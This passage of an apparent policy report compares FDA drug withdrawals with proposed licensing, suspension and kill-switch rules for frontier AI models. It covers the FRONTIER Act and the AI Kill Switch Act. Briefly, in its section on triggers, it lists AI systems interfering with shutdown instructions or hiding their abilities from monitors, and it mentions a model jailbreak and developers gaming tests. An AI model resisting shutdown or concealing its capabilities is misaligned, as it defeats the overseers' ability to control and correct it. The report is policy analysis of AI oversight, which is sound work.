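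The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several parts of the administration review each model for 30 days before release. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

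Outsiders also can't tell what evidence would lead officials to remove a model already in use. In August, senators asked what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model's "continued deployment" (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, Senator Schiff's office, 2026). The June order offers little guidance because it used export controls that were poorly suited to the purpose. According to Harvard Law Review, the department could in principle have put the models on its standing list of controlled items. But a Biden-era rule was to add the entry covering model weights, and the department had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

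Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 would set clearer rules for suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act, still in committee in September according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary order a suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would also require large developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office. Neither bill would create a licence, but both address questions that a licensing law would have to answer, such as who can suspend a model.

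### The case against licensing

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, call an FDA for algorithms a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". The drug record gives their view some support, because a regulator that refuses too many good products gets few complaints. AI Now, which favours stronger regulation, concedes that the FDA's requirements hold back competition between companies. *Certified Safe* lists the effect on America's lead in AI among the problems that need much more work before licensing could succeed.

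Other critics worry about political abuse. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power, and prefers voluntary testing. The Center for American Progress wants a law to govern frontier models but shares the worry. It points out that under the secret framework, officials could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. Recent events make these fears plausible. A judge found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and FDA's reversal on Elevidys followed pressure from people with access to the president.

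But the danger would remain even if Congress passed no licensing law. Officials took Claude Fable 5 off the market without one, and they never had to publish their evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, an arbitrary system that acts after the fact. A statute could require written reasons, a hearing and court review. Loesel could fairly reply that a licence would give officials a second way to apply pressure, because they could quietly refuse a model before it had any users to protest. That is a good reason to limit what officials may consider and to let developers challenge refusals as well as revocations.

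A licence for publishing model weights might also restrict speech, a problem the FDA does not have when it regulates pills. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

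### How AI models differ from drugs

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once. Anthropic did so about five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived, while some stock of Makena stayed with doctors and pharmacies after FDA's order. The developer can usually offer an older version instead, so users lose less than Makena's patients did. It can also block one kind of request or one group of users. FDA has much less control over how people use a drug, as off-label use of Avastin showed.

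Switching a model off quickly would save little time if the legal procedure stayed slow. None of Makena's 913 days were spent physically removing the drug, and revoking an AI licence could take just as long under a law that kept the model in service until a final order. Sudden removal also causes problems, because every hospital or power company that depends on the model loses it at the same moment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) therefore directs the Secretary to consider the effect on critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules.

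None of this works for open weights. As Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of a model once it has published the weights. A regulator could order the developer to stop offering downloads and cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which would inconvenience ordinary users. But anyone who already had a copy and suitable hardware could go on using it, whereas supplies of a withdrawn drug eventually run out. A regulator deciding whether to license open weights should therefore assume that it can't reverse the decision, and demand correspondingly strong evidence. The American framework instead leaves open models out, and Axios reports that it disclaims any restriction on them after release.

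Models are also replaced quickly. GPT-4o was about a year old when OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT, so a case as long as Makena's would outlast many models. A developer might not need to win the case, because it could keep selling the model until a successor was ready. But quick replacement also limits the damage a bad model does and gives users less time to become dependent on it, unless the successor has the same flaw. A law would have to say whether revoking a licence also covers lightly modified versions, or developers could avoid the revocation by renaming the model. This problem is smaller for drugs because, as AI Now notes, a drug is a fixed object while AI systems keep changing.

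AI may also cause harm in ways that drug regulators seldom face. Officials counted deaths and illnesses from phenformin and Ixchiq as they accumulated, but a model might help someone carry out one enormous cyberattack without smaller harms coming first. To prevent such an attack, officials would have to act on evidence from tests and near misses, before anyone was harmed.

Smaller harms could be common but hard to trace, like the heart attacks that Vioxx caused. Showing that Vioxx was responsible took a trial with a placebo group, and a regulator can't easily find a comparison group of people whom AI has not affected. An attacker may also use several models, or one model inside another company's product. Doctors mostly failed to report heart attacks in Vioxx patients to FDA, but the developer of a hosted model can keep records of what users ask and what the model answers, and search them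 directly. The regulator would need access to those records, since a developer has the same conflict of interest that Merck had.

A drug's risks fall mainly on the people who take it, which affects how much weight their wishes deserve. The women who wanted Lotronex back were accepting a risk to themselves. AI Now points out that companies and public bodies often use AI on other people, who may not know about it and can't refuse. When a model's users protest its removal, they may be asking to keep a risk that falls mostly on others.

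The drug cases about effectiveness may not transfer well. FDA withdrew Makena because a trial had failed to confirm a particular benefit its sponsor had claimed. AI Now observes that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and that developers seldom make specific claims that a regulator could test. An AI authority would probably revoke licences mainly for danger or false statements. Drugs removed for danger left the market faster once someone proposed removing them, so revoking an AI licence may take less than the 30 months Makena took. But the Tavneos dispute, which is partly about a false statement, shows that such cases can drag on too.

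### How slow removal should affect approval

This example is the report's own, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose an authority can license a model now or wait S months for evidence that will settle whether it is safe. If the model is safe, licensing it now benefits the public by b in each of those months. If it is unsafe, it does harm h each month for the S months until the evidence arrives and the W more months the authority takes to remove it.

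Let p be the chance that the model is unsound. Early release then pays on average if

(1 − p) × b × S > p × h × (S + W),

or, rearranged, if

p < bS / (bS + h(S + W)).

The table gives this limit for the case where the monthly harm of a bad model equals the monthly benefit of a good one. A W of 8 months is about how long Pepaxto's case took from notice to decision, and a W of 30 months is how long Makena's took.

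| Evidence arrives after | Immediate removal (W = 0) | W = 8 months | W = 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| 6 months | 50% | 30% | 14% |

If evidence takes two years and removal is immediate, the authority can accept a 50% chance that the model is bad. If removal takes 30 months, it should accept no more than 31%. If evidence takes only six months and removal still takes 30, the limit falls to 14%, because waiting for the evidence would delay a good model by only six months, while approving a bad one would leave it in use for three years.

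The limits are much lower if a bad model's harm (h) exceeds a good model's benefit (b). If h is ten times b and evidence of harm arrives after six months, the limit is 9% when the model is removed immediately and under 2% when removal requires a 30-month case.

Slow removal therefore also hurts developers of good models, because a cautious authority has to hold back more of them. Developers as a group have reason to support a fast procedure before any dispute begins. A developer already facing revocation would want a slow one, so Congress would do better to settle the procedure before the first case.

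The 14% limit would be higher for a model with a short product life. If the developer is going to replace the model after 12 months anyway, and the successor is safe, the harm lasts 12 months instead of 36 and the limit rises to 33%. Open weights can never be fully removed, so the limit falls towards zero unless the model becomes less dangerous as it ages.

The example's biggest omission is irreversible harm. If a model helps someone kill thousands of people in its first week, a fast revocation procedure won't save them, so for that kind of risk the authority should care far more about testing before release than about W. The formula also assumes steady harm, though harm will grow if more people use the model during the dispute. It ignores the disruption to people who depend on the model and would have to switch, and the chance that the authority removes a sound model by mistake.

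It also assumes that the evidence will arrive on schedule whether or not the model is released, but some evidence comes only from use. Fable's jailbreak, for example, was discovered after the model launched. Releasing a model to a few organisations, as with GPT-5.6, is a reasonable compromise because it produces some of this evidence while exposing fewer people to harm.

### Licences that expire unless renewed

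An ordinary drug approval lasts until FDA withdraws it, so a sponsor loses nothing if new evidence never appears. If an AI licence ended on a fixed date, the developer would have to produce evidence to renew it, and would lose sales if it was late. The contested drug cases don't test this directly, because accelerated approvals don't expire either, but many confirmatory trials ran late while sponsors kept selling the drugs, which is indirect evidence for it.

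*Certified Safe* rejects regular renewal because AI moves so fast. That is a fair objection to a five-year licence, which would outlast most models, but it doesn't rule out one of six or twelve months. A harder problem arises if the regulator hasn't finished its review when the licence ends. The expiry date means little if the licence continues anyway, but if it lapses, users could lose a sound model because of a backlog, and an office as short of staff as the EU's would probably have backlogs. Frequent renewals would also give officials regular chances to punish a developer they disliked. Expiry dates are therefore best kept for models licensed on incomplete evidence, with a short automatic extension if the developer filed its results on time.

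### Follow-up tests begun before release

The FDA can now require a drug's confirmatory trial to be under way by the time it grants accelerated approval. Among cancer uses that lost their accelerated approval, those whose trials had begun by the time of approval lost it sooner. But that evidence is weak, and Makena's trial was slow even though it started early.

Early tests could work better for AI than for drugs. Makena's trial struggled to recruit American women once doctors could prescribe the drug, but testers can examine a hosted model as easily after release as before, and they don't need a group of people to go without it.

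But a plan written before release may test for the wrong things. *Certified Safe* notes that new software built around a model can make it more capable after launch, so it recommends repeating the tests with the best methods available at the time. Developers may also cheat. The paper cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and suggests that an AI regulator keep some experiments private and repeat others itself. The Tavneos case supports this advice, because FDA relied on an analysis that the company's staff had changed after seeing the results.

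### Triggers fixed in advance

Makena's failed trial allowed the FDA to withdraw the drug but did not require it to, which left room for years of argument. An authority could shorten such arguments by stating in a frontier AI licence which findings will lead to suspension.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a list of this kind, which includes unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, and a system hiding its abilities from monitors. The Secretary could act only after such an incident had occurred. The FRONTIER Act would allow earlier action. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, the Secretary would need to find a "present or impending" risk that a model would contribute to a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of a specified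 kind that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

Precise triggers are easy to apply, but they can miss dangers that nobody foresaw and sometimes remove products that later prove useful to some patients, as Iressa did. It would be safer for a trigger to suspend the licence and make the developer prove that the model is safe than to end the licence automatically. The authority would still need a general power to act on dangers that the triggers don't cover.

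### A separate decision-maker

The drug cases give only mixed support to Graham's view that officials are slow to act against products they have approved. Having different officials argue and decide a case did not make Avastin's slow, though it may have delayed Makena's somewhat.

The FRONTIER Act would involve outsiders without letting them make the decision. The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess their safety measures. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary. Such an organisation would have no earlier approval to defend. But the developer would choose and presumably pay it, and AI Now criticises FDA's own dependence on industry fees. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this objection, because the bill would require an annual report on these organisations' independence.

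Prasad's departure during the Elevidys dispute, reportedly on the White House's orders, suggests that protecting the decision-maker from dismissal during a case might do more good than moving the decision to another office. This protection would also make a bad decision-maker harder to remove, so a court would have to be able to overturn the decision quickly.

### Suspension while the dispute continues

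This remedy would change a developer's incentives more than any other. Makena's sponsor could keep selling the drug during its case, whereas Anthropic lost its best model at once and soon reached an agreement. Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically, and the developer could then go to a federal appeals court.

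A temporary order risks becoming permanent in practice, as it did for Ixchiq, whose maker gave up the vaccine's American licence without a hearing. AI developers would be more exposed to this risk because their products become obsolete faster. Even a mistaken suspension of only a few months could use up much of a model's commercial life, and its customers could switch permanently to a rival.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the Kill Switch Act. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. This reverses the rule in FDA's effectiveness cases, where the manufacturer bears the burden of proof. Placing the burden on the government is reasonable for an emergency order, when the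 developer has had little time to gather evidence, but less so for a full revocation. Even under this bill, a provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model offline for 135 days.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It would not cover lesser harms, such as a model that encourages delusions in vulnerable users. For those, an authority could copy Britain's approach to Tavneos and bar new users while letting existing users keep access until it decides.

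### Planned wind-downs

Phenformin's users and Britain's existing Tavneos patients got time to change treatment, but Makena's users did not, because the FDA saw no benefit that they would lose by stopping. The common principle is that users should get time if stopping suddenly would hurt them and they can use the time to switch to an alternative.

A wind-down also prolongs the harm, as phenformin's probably did. If a model is dangerous because criminals can misuse it, advance notice would help them by telling them how long they had left to use it. An authority could restore such a model for users it had vetted, as the Commerce Department did with Claude Mythos 5, while everyone else waited. Gradual withdrawal makes more sense for a model that harms people who depend on it, because they may need help to stop using it.

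Developers could also prepare for a model's removal. The Kill Switch Act suggests moving essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A licence could require the developer to keep one earlier version ready, and require hospitals and utilities to test whether they can work with it. This would cost money. The older model might also share the newer one's flaw, so the most important users would need a backup from a different company. The Defense Department drew this lesson from replacing Claude.
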